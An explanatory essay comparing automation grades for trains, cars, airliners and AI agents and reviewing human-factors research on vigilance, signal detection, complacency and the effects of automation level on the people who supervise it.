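# What Automation Asks of the People Who Remain: Trains, Aircraft, Cars and AI Agents

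## The grades of automation and the jobs they leave to people

Scales of automation rank machines by how much of a job they do, and so by how much they leave to a person. Railways use grades of automation (GoA) from GoA0 to GoA4. The standard J3016 defines levels 0 to 5 for road vehicles. Airliners have no official ranking, and their pilots switch individual automated devices on and off. Researchers have also proposed scales for AI agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little or no instruction between steps.

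Each grade of automation also leaves people a job that requires attention, skill and authority. The demands on attention depend on what the person must notice, for how long, and whether anything prompts them. Skill is the ability to act well once they have noticed, and authority is the recognised power to stop, overrule or release the machine. A person can have either skill or authority without the other. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, asks for both when an obstacle detector has stopped a train with no staff on board. Under its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), only someone who is authorised and competent to judge should let the train continue. That person must first record the suspected cause, how staff resolved it, and that it is safe to go on.

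### Trains

An automated railway relies mainly on two systems. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or its movement authority, the stretch of line it has permission to enter, whether or not a person is driving. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates, brakes and stops the train in place of the driver. The glossary entry *Grade of Automation*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), defines the grade by how staff and system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train. *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation* (Brandenburger, 2022) sorts those functions into four groups: safe movement, speed control, doors, and dealing with disruptions.

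Safe train movement requires a correctly set route, enough distance between trains, and a safe speed. At GoA0, the driver handles nearly all of this by sight, although a technical system may control the points. Ordinary tram driving is the usual example, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges* notes. At GoA1, the signalling system sets the route and keeps trains apart, while the driver still chooses the speed and ATP supervises it. From GoA2 upwards, the system handles all three.

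Speed control passes from the driver to ATO at GoA2. The driver starts the automatic run, and ATO then drives to the next stop. The table that the Office of Rail and Road reprints from the metro safety standard still lists acceleration and braking at GoA2 under operations staff. According to a note beneath the table, this means that staff are responsible for those tasks, though a technical system may perform them.

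Up to GoA2, the driver is responsible for the doors and departure, although the doors may already work automatically. At GoA3, either an attendant on the train or the system handles them. At GoA4, the system must confirm that the train may leave. The Office of Rail and Road expects such a train to be unable to leave a platform while an emergency alarm is outstanding, any train door or platform barrier is not proved closed, or a sensor detects an obstacle.

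Handling disruptions is the last job that automation takes from onboard staff. Up to GoA3, someone on board deals with fire, smoke, derailment, evacuation and faults. At GoA4, the system, control-centre staff or both do this. *Automation in Railway* (Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, 2024) describes a resulting new job, the remote train operator. When an automatic train halts because of a faulty door or animals on the track, the operator receives a request, assesses the scene through cameras on the front of the train, drives the train clear remotely and hands it back to the automation. If remote control does not solve the problem on a GoA4 train, technical staff have to travel to it.

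The four groups obscure the GoA2 driver's most important task, which is looking out for obstacles and people on the line. ATP has data on where other trains are and how fast this one may go, but it does not detect a fallen tree. Until GoA3, people have to do that, so a GoA2 driver with little to do by hand still has to check that the track ahead is clear.

All of these grades are in use on real railways. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, roughly matches GoA3, and metros have run at GoA4 for more than thirty years. Main lines are behind metros. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), from a group of European railways that use the common signalling system, contains agreed requirements only for GoA1 and GoA2, and lists those for GoA3 and GoA4 for information. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a main-line GoA4 demonstrator that ran between yard and platforms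 and coupled and uncoupled by itself. A remote operation centre in Utrecht was still on standby to monitor the train and drive it if necessary.

### Cars

The engineering body SAE International last revised J3016, its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, in September 2026. J3016's levels are easiest to follow by asking who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, and who is the fallback when the automation can no longer handle the driving.

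At level 0 the driver steers and controls speed. A level 1 feature takes on one of these tasks, for example by holding a distance to the car in front, and a level 2 feature takes on both. At levels 1 and 2 the driver must still supervise continually and intervene when needed, so a level 2 driver may have nothing to do with hands or feet and yet be as responsible for what happens on the road as the driver of a car with no automation. From level 3 the system does all the driving while it is engaged, including all the monitoring of the road.

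Level 3 and level 4 features both perform the driving task, but only level 4 includes the fallback, which is the response when the system has a fault or leaves the conditions it can handle. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a level 3 traffic-jam feature that drives on a motorway in dense traffic and needs a human driver once the traffic clears. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's summary of the duties, a level 3 system that detects a fault, or that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, issues a timely request to intervene and disengages after an appropriate interval. The person decides whether and how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing still in a safe place. If nobody responds, a level 3 car may do something cruder,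 such as stopping in its lane. A level 4 car reaches the minimal risk condition without help, and level 5 differs from level 4 only in working under all conditions in which a human could drive.

In the standard, the person at level 3 is called the fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, describes someone who is qualified, able to drive, and receptive both to the system's requests and to evident vehicle failures. This person may look away from the road but must still react, without a request, to a breakdown that they ought to feel or hear.

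SAE International assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so a car can operate at several levels in one journey. It also defines a person's role by what the system is designed for them to do, not by what they actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver but is neglecting the role. This makes sense for a vocabulary, but it means that a level doesn't show whether people can do the job they are given at that level.

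### Aircraft

Aviation has no single official scale of automation, but airliner equipment falls into recognisable steps. In hand flying, a pilot moves the controls and judges the path from the instruments and the view outside. A flight director computes the pitch and bank needed for the chosen path and displays them as guidance on the instruments, but the pilot still moves the controls. The road scale has no equivalent grade, in which the machine works out the manoeuvre and the human carries it out. An autopilot moves the controls to hold the heading, height or speed that the pilots select. A flight management computer stores the whole route, calculates the path and speeds along it, and sends them to the autopilot as targets. The autopilot can then fly much of a long flight from what the crew typed in before take-off.

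Crews combine these steps and move up and down them within one flight. At the highest step, pilots still enter data, check what the automation is set to do next, and take over when it does something else. Two pilots now share that work, though manufacturers and some regulators have looked at proposals for one pilot to do it alone, either for part of the cruise while the other rests or for the whole flight.

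### AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is the closest thing to a J3016 for AI agents. It defines five levels by the role that the user, either a person or another AI system, plays while the agent works. The paper treats the level as the developer's choice rather than a result of the agent's capability. To illustrate this, it describes an agent that has the same model and tools at each level and receives the same request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

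A user acting as an *operator* plans and does the work, and the agent suggests search queries, summaries or lines of code on demand. A *collaborator* edits the plan together with the agent, keeps some tasks and delegates others, and can take over the agent's share at any time. When the user is a *consultant*, the agent makes the plan and asks for the user's preferences and expertise along the way. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to take over the work directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password, or needs a signature for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

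Consultants and approvers can look alike, since the agent asks both questions. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with the format of a report. The agent asks a consultant what the format should be, whereas it asks an approver to accept or reject a format it has already picked.

### The scales lined up by human role

The transport scales define their levels by what the machine does. Those levels leave people four roles: someone who does the work with technical help, a supervisor who must watch constantly and step in unprompted, a fallback who takes over on request, and a remote rescuer who helps a stuck vehicle. AI agents make two further roles prominent, the approver and the supervisor of many agents.

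| Human role | Train | Car | Airliner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work with technical help | Driver at GoA0 and GoA1 | Driver at levels 0 and 1 | Pilot flying by hand, with or without a flight director | Operator, collaborator |
| Constant supervisor | Driver at GoA2 | Driver at level 2 | Pilots with autopilot and flight management computer engaged | Observer, who can only stop the agent |
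| Fallback on request | No grade of its own | Fallback-ready user at level 3 | Resting pilot whom a colleague or the aircraft calls back | Consultant, who gives directions but may be unable to take over |
| Remote rescuer | Remote train operator at GoA3 and GoA4 | Remote assistant or remote driver at level 4 | None in airline service | Approver, when the agent is stuck |
| Approver | Person who releases a GoA4 train after an obstacle stop | No grade of its own | No step of its own | Approver, before a consequential action |
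| Supervisor of many | Remote train operator with a whole area to cover | Remote staff of a fleet | None in airline service | Person running several agents |

A few of these placings are debatable. The observer is at the top of the agents' ladder but is grouped with the level 2 driver because nothing prompts either of them. To stop an agent in time, the observer has to notice the trouble alone. Feng and colleagues' approver appears twice because the role covers two jobs. One is rescuing a stalled agent, for example by supplying a missing password, and the agent can do no harm while it waits. The other is deciding whether the agent may take an action such as deleting a folder, where careless approval can cause damage.

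The demands differ from row to row. A person who does the driving has to pay attention all the time, but the task holds their attention and keeps them in practice. They have nearly complete authority, although at GoA1 the ATP can override them by braking.

Constant supervisors must pay as much attention as a driver, with little to keep them engaged. They need all of a driver's skill because they may have to take over in any situation, and they have full authority to do so. But they get no signal to intervene, so they alone must judge whether something has gone wrong and take the blame if they intervene when nothing has.

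A person who acts as the fallback on request needs little attention until the request comes, and then a great deal within seconds or minutes. They need a driver's skill and must use it right after a period of not driving. Authority passes from the system to the person at a particular moment, and much depends on whether that moment is the same for both.

A remote rescuer steps in after the machine has stopped and has to work out what is happening from camera images and status messages. Diagnosing the problem matters more in this job than driving smoothly. The rescuer's authority varies considerably. The remote train operator whom Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe takes the controls. For road vehicles, the glossary *Automated Driving Roles* distinguishes a remote driver, who does at least part of the driving, from a remote assistant, who gives information or advice to a system that keeps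 driving itself.

Approvers need to pay attention in short bursts, at times the machine determines. They must be skilled at judging actions they did not plan, often from a brief description. Their authority is unusually explicit because the action can't proceed until they approve it. A person supervising many machines has to divide their attention among them and choose which to help first. Their authority over one machine is of little use while they are busy with another.

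The same number in the table can mean different things for trains and cars. At GoA3 no driver sits in the cab, so it is closer to SAE level 4 than to level 3, which requires someone to stay ready behind the wheel. A train can also run at a given grade only if the equipment on board and along the track both support it, whereas an SAE level describes a feature of the car alone.

The largest mismatch is between GoA2 and level 2, even though in both the machine controls the motion and a person watches. ATO may drive a train only where ETCS, the European Train Control System, guarantees safe movement. EUG states that ATO is not a safety-critical system, so another system must provide any safety function it needs. If ATO drives too fast, the protection system brakes, whether or not the driver is paying attention.

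A level 2 car has no equivalent protection, because no signalling system reserves a stretch of road for it or keeps other vehicles off. Automatic emergency braking comes nearest, but SAE International leaves it off the scale because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. Inattention by a GoA2 driver therefore exposes the train mainly to hazards that ATP cannot detect, such as a person on the line, while inattention by a level 2 driver removes the main defence against any error by the automated steering and speed control. Findings about train drivers cannot be applied to car drivers, or the reverse, without allowing for this difference. Trains also lose this protection when ATP is unavailable, which Brandenburger lists among the situations in which human judgement will remain vital.

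AI agents are closer to cars than to trains in this respect. Developers can confine an agent, for instance by denying it certain tools or running it in a closed environment, but the five levels don't require an independent protection layer beneath it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the leftover jobs are hard before most of these scales existed. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes a two-step argument about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

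Automation takes over the easy work and leaves people the hard part. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, and the operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody designs these leftover tasks as a job, and they typically consist of watching the automation and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails. Even watching is hard, because if a company installs a computer for making better decisions than people do, the people watching it cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

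Automation also removes the practice that the hard part of the job requires. Bainbridge points to studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting with few actions and no overshoot, while beginners made it swing around the target. Timing and the sense of how strongly to act fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may control the plant like a beginner when taking over. If the plant then swings, the cause could be the fault or the operator's own clumsy corrections. Knowledge also depends on use, because people retrieve quickly what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching does not replace. Operators need time to understand the current state of the process as well. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get the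 feel of it, but someone who must take over at once can't do that. Because takeovers happen when something is wrong, they require above-average skill, even though the people taking over have had less practice than average.

The first generation of supervisors makes the arrangement look better than it is, because they rely on skills they learned by doing the job by hand. Their successors will not have those skills. The most reliable automation may also need the most spending on training, because the people who supervise it get the fewest chances to act.

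Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument based on other people's studies, with no new experiment. Testing whether the argument holds for train drivers, pilots or people who oversee software requires evidence from those jobs. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The review relied on published or reported cases, so it cannot show how common the ironies are.

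Researchers disagree about the remedy. Brandenburger objects that ladders of automation suggest a one-way transfer of tasks from people to machines, and would rather give each task to whichever is better at it, an idea that goes back to a list by Paul Fitts in 1951. Bainbridge had already reported the objection that this approach ignores how people stay good at the tasks assigned to them. Brandenburger's own proposal for railways partly addresses her concerns. The automation should detect its own limits and call a remote human for help, so that people don't have to monitor it, but this alone would not keep them in practice.

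Bainbridge also notes that the problem is smaller where shutting down is simple and causes little loss, because the system can shut itself down and give the person time to work out the fault. A metro train can often do this by stopping, though this causes delay and leaves passengers in a tunnel. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so someone or something must keep it flying while the crew think. A car can stop, but stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous. An AI agent can usually pause, but pausing halfway through a change to a database may leave the records in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

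## Why people miss rare failures when their job is to watch

Bainbridge drew on wartime psychology for one of her premises, that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display well for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. The evidence came from research by Norman Mackworth, whom the British air force commissioned in 1943 to find out why its operators were missing German submarines on airborne radar (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

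Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, isolated the most monotonous part of the operator's job, watching for rare signals. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second. Roughly a dozen times in half an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button, so fewer than one jump in a hundred was a signal. A session typically lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half-hour and then declined more slowly until the end.

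Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in many other tasks, including watching for computer intrusions, industrial process control and the supervision of partly automated trains. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes a classification by Parasuraman and Davies in which the demands of the task determine how likely the decline is, how soon it starts and how large it becomes. Half an hour is therefore not a reliable rule for all jobs. In a short history of the subject, Noyes reports that Mackworth's participants were helped by shorter watches, breaks, feedback on their results and, in the short term, amphetamines.

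### Mental exhaustion or a wandering mind

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decline. Some attribute it to mental exhaustion, also known as resource depletion or overload. They hold that watching is hard work that draws on a limited supply of attention, and that a continuous watch gives this supply no time to recover. The best support comes from tasks that burden working memory, the short-term store for information in use. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reviews experiments in which accuracy fell further over time when participants had to remember locations, and others in which tasks that used both spatial and verbal memory produced significant declines. If boredom were the only cause, giving people more to remember should have helped.

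Those who favour underload think the task demands too little, so people start to respond automatically and their thoughts drift. Early versions of this account proposed that repetition lowers arousal, and with it the brain activity needed to pick out a signal. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* argues that low arousal cannot explain why people find these tasks effortful, tiring and stressful. Mind wandering explains this better, perhaps because repeatedly bringing one's attention back to a dull dial takes effort. Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch could restore detection for a while, which is hard to explain by exhaustion because a call is not a rest.

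Resource-control theory combines parts of both accounts. It holds that the supply of attention stays constant while the control that keeps it on the task weakens, so daydreams take a growing share. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested this theory and found that vigilance and executive control declined together. This result is consistent with the theory but does not rule out exhaustion, because a shrinking supply of attention could also weaken control.

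The dispute over whether supervisors miss failures from exhaustion or boredom affects how their jobs should be designed. If they are exhausted, they need shorter watches and less to remember. Giving them more to do would help if they are bored, but would wear them out sooner if they are exhausted. Boredom seems the more likely problem for pilots, whose minds wander when the automation is flying as planned, but breaks should help in either case.

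### Sensitivity and criterion

A supervisor may miss a fault because it looks like normal operation, or because it looks slightly odd and they decide not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two cases.

In the theory, every event gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts from normal events form a bell curve. Faults give more evidence on average, and their amounts form a second bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the supervisor cannot tell a fault from normal operation, and when it is 4, the curves barely overlap. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the supervisor needs before reporting a fault, measured from the midpoint between the peaks.

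Two formulas follow, in which Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Raising c lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A supervisor who becomes more reluctant to stop the machine will make fewer needless stops but also catch fewer faults, even if their eyesight and attention have not changed.

The best criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let β be the odds against a fault, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. A supervisor who wants to keep total costs down should report a fault only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a fault as from a normal event. Below that point, speaking up costs more on average than staying silent. For two bell curves of equal width, this ratio of likelihoods at evidence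 x is e to the power d′x. Setting it equal to β gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d′

Suppose a supervisor sees 1,000 events a day, 2 of them are faults, and d′ is 2. The odds against a fault are 998 to 2, or 499 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 499 and the best criterion is ln β / d′ = 6.21 / 2, or about 3.11. The hit rate is then Φ(1 − 3.11), which is about 2%. Even without fatigue or laziness, the best possible observer catches about one fault a month and misses the other 59 or so, because with 499 normal events for every fault, almost never reporting a fault minimizes errors.

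Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is unrealistic where a miss can kill someone. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β drops to 4.99 and the best criterion to 0.80. The observer then catches about 58% of the faults but also stops the machine unnecessarily about 36 times a day, so only about one stop in 32 is justified. The table adds three variations.

| Case | d′ | β | Best c | Faults caught | False alarms per 1,000 events |
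|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all events are faults, equal costs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 79 |
| 2 faults in 1,000, equal costs | 2 | 499 | 3.11 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 2 faults in 1,000, a miss costs 100 times as much | 2 | 4.99 | 0.80 | 58% | 36 |
| The same, with a clearer display | 3 | 4.99 | 0.54 | 83% | 21 |
| 2 faults in 10,000, a miss costs 100 times as much | 2 | 49.99 | 1.96 | 17% | 1.6 |

Better displays are the only change here that lets supervisors catch more faults with fewer false alarms, because they raise d′, the ability to tell a fault from normal operation. Telling supervisors to be more careful moves only their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before acting, so they catch more faults but also make more false stops. Employers move the criterion too, often without meaning to. If a railway reprimands drivers for needless braking, they will wait for stronger evidence before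 they brake.

In the last row, the machine is ten times as reliable, and the best observer's catch rate falls from 58% to 17%. Over 10,000 events, this observer would miss about 8 of 20 faults before the improvement and, on average, between one and two of the two faults that remain after it. The improvement is still well worth having, but the observer can't be relied on to catch most of the remaining faults. The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves an AI agent's actions when nearly every request is harmless.

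Real supervisors do not know the fault rate or compute β, and their sensitivity may fall during a long watch. The example shows the best that a person with a given sensitivity can do. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually set their criterion.

### What happens when targets become rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how many images contained one. When they cut the share from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

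The formulas correctly predict that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but they predict a larger increase than the searchers showed. If the searchers favoured neither answer when half the images held a target, their 7% miss rate implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 3. An ideal observer with that sensitivity would miss about half of the targets when only 1% of images held one, if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

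Other measurements also suggest that the criterion shifts. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, and decide sooner that nothing is there. Eye tracking shows that they also look at fewer objects in each image. The shift is therefore partly a change in effort, since they stop searching sooner and may never look at the target they miss.

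In some of the misses in these experiments, observers may have seen the target but pressed the wrong key in haste. Other psychologists let observers correct their previous answer, and the observers caught some of their own mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target. These psychologists doubted that rarity would cause so many misses outside the laboratory.

A hospital study bears on that doubt. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, half of them with cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Hasty key presses are an unlikely explanation for errors in clinical reading. But the settings differed in more than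 prevalence. A false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for further tests, while one in the session did not, so the consequences of errors, which affect β, changed along with the odds of cancer.

Supervisors also have to watch for many kinds of fault, some much rarer than others. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, of which 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these very rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A supervisor who deals with faults every day may therefore notice the familiar kinds but miss one that comes up once in a career.

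The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised the detection of rare targets. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if the bursts shifted people's criterion for reporting a target without changing their sensitivity. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found some benefit from adding probe trials to a search task. Such remedies are hard to transfer to a moving vehicle, since a railway can't put a real person on the track to keep its drivers alert the way an airport can add a picture of a gun to an X-ray image.

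Search experiments also differ from the clock test in how long the signal stays visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while an X-ray or a mammogram stays in view until the reader moves on. A train driver watching for people on the line is closer to Mackworth's participants, because the chance to see a hazard passes. Someone reading an AI agent's log can take as long as they want, like a radiologist, but may still stop too soon.

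### Complacency and automation bias

These participants all did the detecting themselves. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) added software to do it. In the study, 24 adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while the software monitored four gauges. When a pointer strayed, the software normally lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green OK light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key within ten seconds of the fault starting, after which it cleared itself.

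Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For one group, the software caught a constant number of them, 14 per block for half the group and 9 for the rest. For the second group, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters switched the software off for the last two blocks.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven, people whose software varied caught significantly more of the failures, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. People with steady software continued to catch few. They improved once the software stopped working, but did not reach the other group's level.

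Rarity cannot explain this gap, because among the people with steady software, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults in a block or seven. Parasuraman and colleagues propose that when a machine always behaves the same way, people form a fixed view of it early and stop questioning it, which they call complacency, and that a machine that keeps changing prevents this.

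In a follow-up, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 participants in all. The difference between software with steady and varying reliability appeared again, after about 20 minutes. But when participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. So they were able to see the failures, but they looked at the gauges too little when two other tasks competed for their attention.

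That is still an inference, because the experimenters counted detections and not glances. Complacency means checking a system less often than its failure rate warrants, so establishing it requires knowing how often people checked and how often they should have. The 1992 participants were also told to focus on the joystick and the fuel, as well as supervise the gauges, so someone who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions. But both groups received the same instructions, so these can't account for the difference between them. A larger worry is that software that misses one fault in eight is far worse than anything a railway or airline would accept. Parasuraman and colleagues expected the problem to persist at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they did not test this.

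The green light links complacency to automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or relying on its lack of an alert, despite other available evidence. A participant who trusted the light while a pointer was visibly out of range made an error of omission, doing nothing because no alert came. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by shutting down a healthy engine because a decision aid recommends it. Complacent supervisors have not looked at the gauge, so the remedy is to get them to look. That doesn't help with automation bias when a supervisor has already seen the pointer and believed the light instead.

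### Losing track of the situation

Supervisors who notice a failure must still work out what to do. For that they need situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. When the system failed, participants who had relied on it took longer to reach decisions, and slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept, so Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation.

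They attributed the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. People who are given a finished route can follow it without working out what each piece of information means for the choice, as they would have to if they chose the route themselves. They discover the gap in their knowledge only when the advice stops. Competition for attention explains the gauge experiments well, but it cannot be the cause here because the participants had no other task, so supervisors can evidently lose track of a system even while watching it.

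*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested finer divisions of work between person and computer in another control task. The effects did not change steadily as automation increased, but people recovered worse from failures when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

### Does readiness fall with each grade?

If passivity causes the trouble, each increase in automation should leave people less ready to take over. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over manually when needed. Researchers also describe a lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, in which more automation improves results while everything works but worsens them when the automation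 fails.

The main support is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues. They collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The work had four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage or took on later stages. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rank orders that runs from −1 to +1.

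| Measure | Studies | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The average effects are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but results vary widely between studies. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five studies, did not change in four and rose in two. The measure of awareness combined direct tests of what people knew with errors such as following wrong advice, so some of the apparent loss of awareness is actually poor performance. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

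Onnasch and colleagues found a much sharper pattern in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They concluded that the danger comes mostly from letting the machine choose, because people stay informed when they make the choices themselves. However, the −0.90 comes from only the two experiments that measured the return to manual control, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and Manzey, another of the meta-analysis's authors, had worked on both. The idea fits the navigation experiment well, but two related experiments cannot establish the size of the effect.

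Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a simulator that reproduced the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. The operators worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation did not make them significantly worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and it improved their situation awareness on the experimenters' own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer the designers of complex systems.

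Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most damaging objection is that the valve that failed was part of the plant, and the automated procedure system kept working throughout. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, whereas working automation should help people deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between how people do in routine operation and how they do during failures.

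Wickens and colleagues also object to the awareness measure. Operators judged how important various plant readings were at a given moment, but someone may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that the study had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. The operators also reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased, a result Jamieson and Skraaning had given little weight.

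The reply is persuasive about the valve but weaker on the ratings, because the dispute is about performance, and people can feel out of touch and still perform well. The reply also gives no evidence that professionals suffer the effect. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis included few studies of real operators doing complex work, and that it is still unclear whether its results apply to them.

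In an earlier exchange with another researcher, Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more basic doubt. They regard complex technological systems as different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. They doubt that anyone can deduce an operator's performance from a level of automation, and think researchers should derive design principles by observing complex systems. One better simulator study would not settle that disagreement, but a series of studies in which the assistant fails and trained crews have to cope would show whether the predictions are useful.

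The experiments do not support the claim that readiness falls with every grade of automation. They ranked two or more versions of a single aid, and a ranking does not measure the size of the step between versions. They also apply to only some of the steps in trains and cars. A level 1 car feature that holds the distance to the vehicle ahead already chooses an action and carries it out, so the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found most dangerous lies near the bottom of the road scale. In an airliner, a pilot crosses it as soon as they follow a flight director. From GoA3 and SAE level 4 upwards, no driver has to be ready.

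In laboratory tasks, people who have let a machine choose and act for them tend to recover worse when it fails. Whether training and experience protect professionals from this is unknown. There is firmer evidence that people miss signals more often when they are rare, and it includes studies of working radiologists. Whether a person catches a failure also depends on how often the machine fails and how obvious the failure is, and the machine's level of automation doesn't specify either. Two cars can both be level 2 even if one drifts out of its lane every week and the other once in five years. The driver of the second is more likely to be looking elsewhere when it drifts.

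## Train drivers who supervise automatic trains

Train drivers at GoA2 watch a machine that seldom goes wrong, as the participants in those experiments did, but they do it for a living rather than for an hour or two. At a platform, the driver closes the doors, checks that everyone is clear of them and starts the automatic run. ATO then keeps to a speed that suits the timetable and saves energy, while the driver looks out for people, animals, fallen branches and vehicles on level crossings, and checks displays that show the permitted speed, the brake pressure and any faults. ATO alerts the driver to some of its own problems, but the driver usually gets no alert about a person on the track.

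Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of these tasks for Sweden's Iron Ore Line in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*. They observed staff on trains that are still driven manually, and used earlier research to predict what would change at GoA2. The list is a forecast, and they want experts or field observers to check it.

Employers need people who will keep doing this job properly when nothing happens. In *The Impact of Railway Automation on Train Driver Tasks and Skills*, Brandenburger and Naumann present a job analysis from the German Aerospace Center in which 21 raters scored how much various abilities and traits matter for a GoA2 driver, on a seven-point scale. Dependability scored highest (6.43), followed by perseverance (5.86), far vision (5.81) and night vision (5.76). Selective attention scored 5.48, and problem sensitivity, the ability to notice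 that something is going wrong, scored 5.43. Brandenburger and Naumann expect social, perceptual and cognitive skills to matter more than at GoA1, and physical and basic technical skills to matter less.

This suggests that railways should select for reliability, eyesight and attention more than for a feel for machinery. They can't ignore hand skills, though, because control precision scored 5.57, as high as reaction time. The ratings are opinions about what the job demands, so to find out whether dependable people miss fewer hazards, a railway would have to test its recruits and compare their scores with their later driving records.

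### Reactions, attention and fatigue

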